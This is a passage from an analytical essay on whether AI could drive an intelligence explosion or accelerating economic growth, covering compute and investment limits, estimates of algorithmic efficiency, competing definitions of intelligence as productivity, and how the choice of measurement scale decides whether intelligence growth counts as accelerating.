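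If software research depends equally on thinking and on compute for experiments, the total is 0.99, just short of the threshold, even though a growing economy can pay for more experiments.

The assumption about substitution matters even more. With an elasticity of one, a millionfold increase in AI labour doing 5 per cent of tasks roughly doubles a sector's effective labour, and further increases keep raising it. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI labour raises it by only 11 per cent, so after a while the 5 per cent automation would contribute almost nothing more. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out these bottlenecks, which they consider important. Automating new tasks fast enough can still overcome them, but that is a much stronger requirement than automating a fixed 5 per cent.

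Even if growth accelerates, it may do so slowly. In the two-sector example with an eigenvalue of 1.1, the singularity takes 100 years to arrive. Davidson and colleagues also say that an economy close to the threshold may need many decades. In their simulation, the singularity can arrive in six years because AI is already improving fast. The total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012.

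In standard growth equations, investment also becomes working capital immediately, while real factories take time to build. Ord's objection that a singularity needs ever shorter generations is therefore stronger for chip production than for software. The simulation gives good reason to think that several modest feedback loops can together produce rapid growth, but I would not treat six years as a forecast.

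### Factories, power and permission

Larger computing projects may take longer to build. Epoch AI explores what happens if each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year to its lead times. A very large cluster would then be ready around 2035 instead of 2030. Companies could delay the effect on training by moving chips from other uses, which would let them keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two.

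OpenAI's plans, as reported in 2025, also imply a slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the company's spending forecasts to project that its compute will grow at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. It assumes that if compute grows half as fast, AI time horizons do too. This assumption rules out a software explosion from the start, because it excludes software progress without more compute, so the projection is not evidence that such an explosion will fail.

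Power could also be a limit. If compute keeps doubling every seven months, it grows about 380-fold in five years. Even if work per watt doubled every two years, the chips would need about 67 times as much electricity by then. Unlike building more of the same chips, better designs reduce this problem.

Politics could also slow the growth of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Restrictions on using AI would also slow compute growth, because they would reduce the revenue that pays for chips. A government could therefore weaken the economic loop without regulating AI research.

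### Running out of GDP

AI investment can grow much faster than the economy only until it reaches the largest share of output that people are willing to invest. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the possibility that "we 'run out of GDP'", citing forthcoming work by Halperin. Fortune (2024) reported an early version of the concern. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, had warned in 2023 that the hardware for training a single frontier model could theoretically cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s. Since nobody would spend that much, the trend of rising training costs had to end.

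Suppose AI investment starts at 1 per cent of output and doubles every year, while output grows by 3 per cent a year. Investment would reach 20 per cent of output after four and a half years and take up all output after seven. Even if output grew by 30 per cent a year, which is explosive growth by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, investment would reach 20 per cent of output after about seven years.

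Once investment reaches its maximum share of output, it can grow only as fast as output does. With output growing by 3 per cent a year and the price of computing halving every two years, compute grows by about 46 per cent a year and doubles every 22 months instead of every seven. A software explosion could still happen, but the chip feedback loops would depend on AI making the economy grow faster or chips improve faster.

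So far, spending on chips has been based largely on expected earnings. In *Financing the AI boom*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, Doerr and Rees find that AI investment is rising as a share of GDP and that companies will have to rely more on debt and less on their own cash flow. The boom can continue only if AI companies meet high earnings expectations. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of AI developers' spending. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine tenths reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. If these expectations are right, the loop from AI to GDP and back to chips is still weak, though the loop within individual AI companies may be much stronger.

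### Growth without smarter machines

In this kind of model, the productive capacity of the whole economy has to accelerate. This can happen even if no AI system ever becomes more intelligent. Suppose software stops improving, so that every chip runs copies of the same AI and a faster chip runs more of them. In the simplified model, growth still accelerates if AI does more than about 15 per cent of the tasks in chip research, other research and production. Better chips and more factories increase the number of AI workers, which then help to produce still better chips and more factories.

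Trammell and Korinek draw a related distinction in their literature review. Fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, robustly raises the growth rate by a large amount. Automating research, so that machines can improve themselves, would speed up the transformation but may not be enough to cause it. The economy would be transformed in either case, but Good's argument is only about machines that improve themselves.

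Developers could also use the additional chips to train more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues include this as a separate loop, in which better AI raises output, output pays for more training compute, and more training compute produces better AI. This loop can work without progress in algorithms. Total output doesn't show whether developers use new chips for smarter models or for more copies of existing ones.

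If tasks are poor substitutes for each other, growth could keep accelerating only if AI learned to do more and more of the remaining tasks. This weakens the case for growth without smarter machines, because AI systems would need new abilities. However, many specialised systems might do as well as a single, more intelligent one.

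## Ways of defining intelligence as productivity

Whether growth in the number of AI workers counts as an intelligence explosion depends on what intelligence means. One approach is to define it as a kind of productivity. Aghion and colleagues, for example, equated it with productivity at cognitive tasks. If that productivity accelerates, then by definition intelligence does too.

There is no standard definition of intelligence as productivity, and researchers do not agree on a definition of intelligence in general. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six leading candidates: scoring well on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. Of these, only learning efficiently is explicitly about getting a lot out of limited inputs.

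Chen compares definitions using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good definition is exact, simple, useful to science and reasonably close to what people already mean by the word. The time someone takes to run 100 metres is exact and simple, but it is not a measure of intelligence. Productivity measures are useful because they fit directly into growth equations. Their weakness is that they depart from the ordinary meaning of intelligence, since a system's productivity often changes when nothing about the system has changed, and its intelligence should not.

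### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, instead compares AI with people on most cognitive tasks, whether or not anyone pays for them.

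Both definitions set a threshold, so they cannot describe intelligence growing at a rising rate. One could instead measure how much economically valuable work a system does. Cunningham and colleagues suggest in a footnote that, for practical purposes, one could define broad AI capabilities by their economic value, which makes them proportional to output.

But output depends on much more than the worker. An accountant who gets a spreadsheet might check 50 accounts a day instead of 10, without becoming any more intelligent. AI systems benefit in the same way from search engines and programs that run code. If the accountant wrote the spreadsheet, that is some evidence of ability, but a colleague who gets a copy will gain just as much from it.

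The amount of other inputs matters too. Suppose research output is √(N · E), where N is the number of AI workers and E is experimental compute.

| AI workers (N) | Experimental compute (E) | Research output | Output per AI worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 400 | 200 | 2 |
| 200 | 100 | 141 | 0.71 |

Quadrupling the compute doubles output per worker, and doubling the number of workers cuts it by 29 per cent. All the workers are copies of the same system, so if output per worker measured intelligence, the system would become more intelligent when the company bought more chips and less intelligent when it ran more copies. The marginal product has the same problem, because in this example it is always half the average product.

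A further problem is that economic value depends on prices. Suppose an AI system translates as well as a professional, and its widespread use lowers the price of a translated page by 99 per cent. The system then produces 99 per cent less value per page, although its translations are as good as before. OpenAI's definition partly avoids this because it compares performance, not earnings. But prices still affect what counts as "most economically valuable work". When translation becomes almost free, it makes up a smaller share of the work people pay for, so a system that only just met the definition could stop meeting it without losing any ability.

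### Researcher-equivalents

Researcher-equivalents measure an AI workforce by the number of human researchers it could replace. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used an early version of this measure. His unit was the entire community of computer scientists, which he took to be equivalent to about 10,000 machines with the ability of one person. His model has two equations:

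dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 · c

Here c is the size of the community, including machines, R is annual spending on machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both c and x start at 1. If c stayed at 1, x would double every four years. But every new machine joins the community and helps make computing cheaper, so growth accelerates. If R is 0.1, which is enough to buy machines equal to a tenth of the original community in the first year, c becomes infinite after 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and expected c to grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

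He did not offer c as a definition of intelligence, and it would be a strange one, because the community in the equations can grow a hundredfold through copies of one machine that is about as intelligent as a person.

Researcher-equivalents have an advantage over output per worker, because they compare AI with people in the same circumstances. In the example with √(N · E), more experimental compute would make human researchers more productive too, so 100 AI workers that can each replace one person are worth 100 people at any level of E.

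Companies usually observe how much AI speeds up their research, though, and converting that speedup into a number of researchers requires a production function. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and AI doubles its research output. If hiring another 100 researchers would also have doubled output, the AI is equivalent to 100 researchers. If output is instead proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, doubling it would have required 400 researchers in total, so the AI is equivalent to 300.

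For some problems, a researcher's ability can't be converted into an equivalent number of less able people. Tadepalli objects that the standard model lets enough first-year students outdo Alec Radford. Whether they could depends on why each student fails. Suppose each student has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, independently of the others, while an outstanding researcher has a 90 per cent chance. About 2,300 students then have the same chance as the researcher, as long as someone can recognise the right answer among their attempts. But if the solution needs an idea that no student would have, their chance is zero however many of them there are.

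Cunningham and colleagues give one way to adjust the count for ability:

effective researchers = K · C^γ

K is the inference compute used for research and C is a measure of capability. They base C on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and cite estimates that imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. Each additional point on the index is then equivalent to having 16 to 35 per cent more copies, and ten points are equivalent to having 4.5 to 20 times as many. They warn that these figures combine results from two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. Even with a reliable γ, the formula would imply that enough copies of a weak system can match any stronger one.

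Writers disagree about how much more work a larger number of equally able researchers can do. Solomonoff argued in an afterthought to his paper that a machine with n times a person's processing capacity would do much more than n times as much science, because all its parts could share information in detail, while human scientists have to explain things to each other in words. Yudkowsky describes, without endorsing, the opposite possibility that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only logarithmically more than one. If each doubling of their number added as much work as the first copy did alone, a million copies would do about 21 times the work of one. Counting researcher-equivalents is therefore a poor way to predict how much science they will produce.

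### Efficiency as a residual

Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, avoids some of these problems. It does not depend on wages or on how many copies a company runs, and if researchers measure compute in operations, it does not depend on the price of chips either. A new chip that halves the cost of running the same calculation doubles output per dollar but leaves algorithmic efficiency unchanged.

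Researchers often know the price of an answer but not how much computing it took. The main source for Tadepalli's estimate of inference efficiency therefore uses the prices of open-weight models, which any company can download and run, and removes the part of the price decline that comes from better hardware. The remaining improvement is about 3.2-fold a year.

Like total factor productivity, algorithmic efficiency is a residual. Researchers work out how much of the improvement in AI performance comes from greater training compute and attribute the rest to algorithmic efficiency. The rest may include better network designs, cleaner training data and more careful tuning, and it includes any mistakes in measuring compute or performance.

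The best-known estimate for language models, by Anson Ho and co-authors, implies that the compute needed to reach a given performance in initial training fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. However, Parker Whitfill has argued that the most efficient models also tended to be the largest, and that correcting for this may reduce the estimate about tenfold.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual inventions. They trained small versions of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much each swap changed the compute needed to reach the same performance.

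Most of the components Gundlach and colleagues tested made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements together, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network, reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some improvements partly duplicate others. They estimate from other research that the inventions they did not test account for less than another factor of ten. The combined gain is therefore less than 100-fold for small models, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

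### Gains that appear at large scale

Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that help large models much more than small ones. The Transformer is the main example. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. They extrapolate that the ratio was about 77 for the amounts of compute developers used in 2017.

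The second example is the balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data. An influential 2020 recipe used too little data, and a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla corrected it. The mistake mattered little for small training runs but mattered more as the runs grew.

Including these two changes, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the better balance a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Counted in doublings, the two changes make up 88 per cent of the explained gain.

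The evidence for large models is indirect. The largest model tested had about 29 million parameters, tiny compared with the leading models of 2023, so the figure of 352 depends on the trend continuing far beyond that size. It's also unclear which recipe many developers followed. But the difference between small and large models is already clear within the range tested.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the findings imply that efficiency in initial training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over a decade, the same inventions would amount to a 58-fold gain at small scale and a 9,500-fold gain at the frontier.

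Efficiency can even appear to grow when nobody is inventing anything. Suppose a new method's advantage over the old one grows with the fourth root of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the advantage grows by 42 per cent a year and is 34 times as large after ten years. Anyone who uses the old method as the baseline will therefore measure a decade of steady algorithmic progress that disappears when the new method is the baseline.

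This matters for the software feedback loop, because the historical data come from a period when compute was growing, and the loop is supposed to work without such growth. Extrapolating from those data could fail if, for example, capability = min(A, T) · T, so that better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute T. The table shows capability under this formula when T rises tenfold a year until year 2 and then stays fixed.

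| What is really happening | Year 0 (T = 10) | Year 1 (T = 100) | Year 2 (T = 1,000) | Year 3 (T = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability is A · T, and A rises tenfold a year from 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Capability is min(A, T) · T, and A rises tenfold a year from 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Capability is min(A, T) · T, and A is always 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

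An old method with A equal to 1 has a capability of T, so it would need 10 times as much compute to match the models of year 0, 100 times as much in year 1 and 1,000 times as much in year 2. Measured efficiency therefore rises tenfold a year in all three rows, including the last, where no one has discovered anything since year 0. The three cases are indistinguishable until compute stops growing, and then progress continues only in the first.

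The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. Most growth models assume the first row, where efficiency and training compute multiply each other. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption in their calculations but note that Gundlach's results cast doubt on it. One of Davidson and Houlden's adjustments, which lowers their estimated return from 3 to 1.7, partly allows for the problem.

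Even a perfect measurement of training efficiency would describe a training method, not a finished model. If two companies produce models that give exactly the same answers, but one company needs ten times as much compute for training, its method is a tenth as efficient even though the two models are equally intelligent.

### Optimization power divided by resources

Intelligence can also be defined by how well an agent achieves its goals. In a survey chapter on the intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, a formula Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a few years earlier. Optimization power is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes it prefers.

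Yudkowsky suggested measuring an agent's optimization power in bits. His measure ranks all possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit. If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent achieves the eighth best, the fraction is 1 in 128, or seven bits.

This is the most literal of the candidate definitions of intelligence as productivity, but dividing by resources strongly affects the scores. An AI system that achieves a 1-in-1,000 outcome (ten bits) with one hour of computing scores ten bits an hour. One that achieves a 1-in-a-million outcome (20 bits) with four hours scores only five, although its outcome was a thousand times less likely to happen by chance. A bacterium uses so little energy that it might outscore a person. Doubling an AI system's hardware would lower its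 score unless its optimization power at least doubled, even though extra hardware is one of the main ways people expect AI to overtake human intelligence.

One possible fix is to treat resources inside the agent differently from resources outside it. A bigger brain helps someone choose better among their options, while a bigger bank account gives them more options. A company that wins a contract because it can afford to sell at a loss has not outwitted its competitors. A fair comparison would therefore give every agent the same information and available actions, and measure which one chooses best.

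Drawing the line between inside and outside can be difficult. Many people solve problems better with pen and paper, which are outside the brain but play a part in the thinking. For AI, the line is even less obvious, since a developer can connect a model to a database or a second model and sell the combination as one system.

### Learning and achieving goals

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His measure accounts for how much relevant knowledge the system started with, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are from the ones it practised.

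Chollet's definition of intelligence is also a kind of productivity, with skill as the output and experience as the input. If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn a new board game equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. Unlike output per worker, this measure doesn't change when chips become cheaper or a company runs more copies of a system.

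However, Chollet's measure is a poor match for the growth models. An AI system might do excellent research after learning from far more text than any person could read. It would be an inefficient learner in Chollet's sense, but it could still greatly speed up AI research.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence", from 2007, does not divide by anything. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

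intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) · V

V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled so that the total is finite. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. No one can calculate the sum exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

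The formula depends only on which actions the agent takes. An agent that needs a data centre gets the same score as one that runs on a phone if both take the same actions. More hardware raises the score when it leads to better actions. This makes the formula closer to the ordinary meaning of intelligence than Yudkowsky's ratio is.

The ability to achieve goals can still be very different from cognitive ability in the everyday sense. Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago and may be somewhat smaller, but people can now build skyscrapers and fly to the Moon because they have tools, institutions and the knowledge of earlier generations. Human intelligence has therefore risen enormously if it is measured by what people can achieve, even though what one person could work out alone may hardly have changed.

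### The system and its surroundings

Some of the candidates describe an AI system itself, and others describe the system together with its tools, colleagues and prices.

| Measure | What it describes | What can change it while the AI system stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Output or economic value per AI worker | A system in its surroundings | Tools, experimental compute, number of copies, prices |
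| Researcher-equivalents | A workforce | Number of chips, skill of the human researchers used for comparison |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | A training method | Better methods, size of the training run, choice of old method for comparison |
| Optimization power divided by resources | A system in its surroundings, unless tools and available actions are fixed | Money, tools, and chip prices if resources are counted in dollars |
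| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | A system | Choice of test tasks |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | A system | Choice of programming language used to measure K |

Even the last two measures depend on a choice of tasks and environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that every intelligent being succeeds only under particular conditions. People can achieve hardly any of their goals in the deep sea or interstellar space, and a server running a language model can do nothing in a desert without power. They argue that there is no neutral way to weigh all possible goals and environments against each other, which is also a problem for putting intelligence on a single scale.

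A narrower approach is to compare the productivity of two systems that have the same chips, tools and experimental compute, so that any difference in output must come from the systems themselves. A company might choose an AI system for research this way, and the approach avoids the problem with √(N · E).

But which system is more productive can depend on the setting. Suppose system 1 is good at reasoning from little evidence, and system 2 is good at running many experiments quickly. With 1 unit of experimental compute, system 1 produces 10 units of research and system 2 produces 5. With 100 units of compute, system 1 produces 20 and system 2 produces 50. Neither system has changed, but system 1 goes from being twice as productive as system 2 to less than half as productive.

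## Whether productivity gives intelligence a scale

If researchers agreed on one set of tasks, tools and chips for comparing AI systems, they could rank the systems, but the ranking would not show whether intelligence had doubled or how fast it was growing.

### Order, intervals and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Coming second in a race doesn't mean a runner was half as fast as the winner. An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has equal steps and a zero that means "none". Two kilometres is twice as far as one, and the ratio is the same in miles.

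Percentage changes are meaningful only on a ratio scale. If a city warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the number on the thermometer rises by 100 per cent. In Fahrenheit the same change is from 50 to 68, a rise of 36 per cent.

Test scores usually don't provide such a scale. A forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the y is the vertical axis of a graph), describes two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 in maths. The first is not 50 per cent better at maths, since on an easier test they might have scored 9 and 8. Even the steps between scores may be unequal. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that average accuracy measures capability only if every question is equally informative about it.

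Productivity has a ratio scale, which is its main attraction as a measure of intelligence. A system that proves 200 theorems a day on given chips is twice as productive as one that proves 100 equally hard ones, and zero means no theorems. But the first system is twice as intelligent only if intelligence is proportional to productivity. Someone could equally assume that intelligence is proportional to the square root of productivity, or to its logarithm, and counting theorems would not show which assumption is right.

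### Does intelligence keep up with computing power?

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing resources behind it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

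He also cites evidence about performance from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compares computing power with results in five fields.

| Field | Measure of performance | Change with ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% |
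| Weather | Error in temperature forecasts three days ahead | −0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells, adjusted for the time trend | +43 percentage points | 85% |

The protein result is based on only five systems, but the pattern is similar in every case, with computing power growing exponentially and performance improving by roughly equal steps. Thorstad infers that intelligence would grow exponentially only if computing power grew faster than exponentially.

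The chess result looks different on another scale. Elo ratings predict the results of games. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one (counting a draw as half a win), and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one, so the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the odds. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019, while their computing power grew by 38 per cent a year.

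| Years of average progress | Gain in rating | Odds against the original program | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 376 | 9 to 1 | 25 |
| 20 | 752 | 76 to 1 | 630 |
| 40 | 1,504 | 5,800 to 1 | 390,000 |

Progress is linear when measured in ratings and exponential when measured in odds, which double about every three years. Odds grow more slowly than computing power, because a tenfold increase in computing power only quadruples them. Thorstad is therefore right that the relationship is sublinear, meaning less than proportional, on both scales. But his inference about exponential growth does not follow from sublinearity alone. If intelligence were proportional to the square root of the number of transistors, it would also have grown exponentially, to about 5,700 times its 1972 level. His inference holds if intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of the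 number of transistors, and that depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

Neither chess ratings nor the odds they imply are an obvious measure of intelligence. The program Stockfish had a rating of 3547 in 2021, and the highest rating any human has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Stockfish's rating is 23 per cent higher, but if the rating bodies added 1,000 points to everybody's rating, it would be only 17 per cent higher and the predicted results of games would be the same. The gap implies odds of 46 to one in Stockfish's favour, assuming that ratings for people and programs are comparable, but those odds only measure how likely each is to win at chess.

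The arbitrary zero of chess ratings also affects a comparison that Thompson and colleagues make. They fit a power law in which 1 per cent more computing power raises a chess rating by about 0.05 per cent, and contrast this with estimates that 1 per cent more physical capital raises national output by 0.25 to 0.4 per cent. The contrast has little meaning for chess, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the 0.05 per cent figure.

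Thorstad's argument is stronger for weather forecasts. Degrees of error have a true zero, and the average error three days ahead fell only from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Even if we define accuracy as one divided by the error, it did not quite double in 45 years, despite an enormous increase in computing power. But the usual measures in weather, protein folding and oil exploration all have a best possible value. A success rate, for example, cannot pass 100 per cent however intelligent the system is, so it can't grow exponentially for long.

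Thorstad invites his opponents to propose other measures that show consistent exponential growth, and says nobody has yet offered a plausible one. METR's time horizon, introduced the year after his paper appeared, is an obvious candidate because it has doubled every few months.

### Which scale an explosion needs

Thorstad thinks anyone who claims enormous increases in intelligence should define intelligence in a way that makes sense of a 33-million-fold increase, and explain why intelligence in that sense has the effects they expect, such as a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

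This demand is fair, but its two parts are hard to meet at once. The odds scale gives a 5,800-fold increase in chess strength a clear meaning, but there is no reason to think the stronger program is 5,800 times better at designing chess programs.

The kind of scale needed depends on the claim. Good's ultraintelligent machine only has to far surpass people, which requires a ranking and some idea of a large gap. Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. An interval scale is enough for this, because it compares two gaps. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel require a machine with general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, which needs a ratio scale. The claim that the relative growth rate of intelligence is rising also needs a ratio scale.

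Researchers can model the software feedback loop without a ratio scale for intelligence. They need to estimate how much faster research becomes when AI improves, and they can measure the results of that research in algorithmic efficiency, which has a ratio scale because compute does.

### What survives a change of scale

Rescaling a quantity means replacing each of its values with another number while keeping the order the same. The table shows a quantity A that doubles every year and two rescaled versions of it.

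| Scale | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Relative growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-2 logarithm of A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Falls from 100% to 25% a year |
| A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Stays at 100% a year |
| 2 to the power A | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | Rises from 300% to 6.6 million % a year |

If all we know about intelligence is its order, the same history can count as a slowdown, as steady growth or as an explosion.

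Some changes of scale, such as squaring A or taking its square root, are harmless because they only multiply the relative growth rate by a constant, so a rate that was rising still rises. Tadepalli's model depends on this because, as he notes, its level of technology has no natural units. If he measured technology by the square of A instead, the exponents η, μ and β would all halve. His efficiency and capability returns depend only on the ratios of these exponents and on quantities that do not change, so the conditions for an explosion would be the same.

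A finite-time singularity persists under much more drastic changes of scale. The hyperbolic path that starts at 1 and reaches 2 in year 5, 10 in year 9 and 100 in year 9.9 becomes infinite in year 10. Its base-10 logarithm is only 0, 0.3, 1 and 2 at those dates, but it also becomes infinite in year 10, as does the path on every other increasing scale without an upper bound. On a bounded scale such as A/(1 + A), the path rises from 50 per cent to 67, 91 and 99 per cent and reaches 100 per cent in year 10 without becoming infinite. The singularity is therefore the most robust feature of these models, although Ord doubts that anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite.

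The strength of a feedback loop also stays the same when the scale for capability changes. In the software loop, better efficiency A raises capability C, and higher capability raises the pace of progress, P = dA/dt. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the pace by 0.3 per cent, the strength of the loop is the product, 0.6. If capability is instead measured by D = C³, 1 per cent more efficiency raises D by about 6 per cent and 1 per cent more D raises the pace by 0.1 per cent, so the product is still 0.6.

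The chain rule of calculus shows that this works for any smooth, increasing rescaling D of C, as long as both are positive. The two elasticities become:

elasticity of D to A = (elasticity of D to C) × (elasticity of C to A)

elasticity of P to D = (elasticity of P to C) / (elasticity of D to C)

Multiplying them cancels the elasticity of D to C and leaves the original product, as Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote. Economists can therefore work out whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates without knowing the right scale for intelligence. Similarly, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) constructs a price index for AI services that adjusts for the models' capability. The zero and unit of its capability scale are arbitrary, but neither affects the index.

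But the cancellation works only because capability is an intermediate step. To find out whether capability itself accelerates, we need its own growth rate:

growth rate of C = (elasticity of C to A) × (growth rate of A)

The elasticity now stays in the formula. If it falls as efficiency improves, the growth rate of capability can fall while that of efficiency rises. Cunningham and colleagues call the percentage change in this elasticity, for each 1 per cent improvement in efficiency, a superelasticity. With E as the total percentage increase in the pace of progress for each 1 per cent increase in efficiency, capability accelerates when:

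E + superelasticity > 1

Two researchers could agree on every fact about algorithms and the pace of research and still disagree about whether there is an intelligence explosion, because they use different scales for C.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index works much like a chess rating, with benchmarks as the opponents. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method. They assume that a model with capability C gets the following score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

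score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D, its score is 50 per cent. The slope α is low for a benchmark with a wide mix of easy and hard questions. A computer fits C, D and α to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through the scores of other models that link their tests.

The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, which uses a somewhat different statistical model, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

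Epoch AI explains that absolute values of the index are meaningless, but that a jump of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The equal steps come from the assumed formula, though. If we replace each capability C by c = e^C and each difficulty D by d = e^D, the formula becomes:

score = 1 / (1 + (d/c)^α)

It predicts exactly the same scores, so no benchmark result can show whether C or c is the better measure of capability.

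Cunningham and colleagues use e^ECI in their calibration of the feedback loop, where ECI is the index, so each additional point multiplies capability by 2.7. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that 1 per cent more training compute raises e^ECI by about 6.5 per cent, so ten times the compute adds about 15 points. The table compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5 on five scales.

| Scale | GPT-5 compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
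|---|---|
| Original scale of Ho and colleagues (1.81 and 2.65) | 46% higher |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (130 and 150) | 15% higher |
| Time horizon, if it doubles every 5 points | 16 times as long |
| Training compute needed with the same algorithms | 22 times as much |
| e^ECI | 485 million times as high |

Cunningham and colleagues think the superelasticity is close to zero, because the index has risen nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute. That is good evidence for the linear trend, but the constant elasticity comes from treating capability as the exponential of the index. If capability were the index itself, its elasticity to efficiency would be 6.5/150 at GPT-5's level and would fall as the index rose, so E would have to exceed about 1.04 for capability to accelerate. If Epoch AI had set the index's zero at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 would score 20, and E would have to exceed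 about 1.33.

Taking the exponential is a reasonable convention. A steady gain in points then counts as steady growth, and a rising number of points per year counts as acceleration, wherever the zero is. By this standard, there may already have been some acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Their method for detecting a change in trend is not very reliable, since it also detected an acceleration in an average of 38 per cent of simulations that had none. According to the forum post, developers also choose benchmarks partly to suit the current models, so an acceleration in both the index and the time horizon may be an error that the two measures share.

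Some uses of the index avoid the problem of scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms raised capability by 0.297 units a year at fixed compute, and that capability rises by 0.168 units when the natural logarithm of compute rises by one. Dividing the first number by the second cancels the unit and implies that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year. The estimate ranges from no improvement to 50-fold a year, but only because the data are poor.

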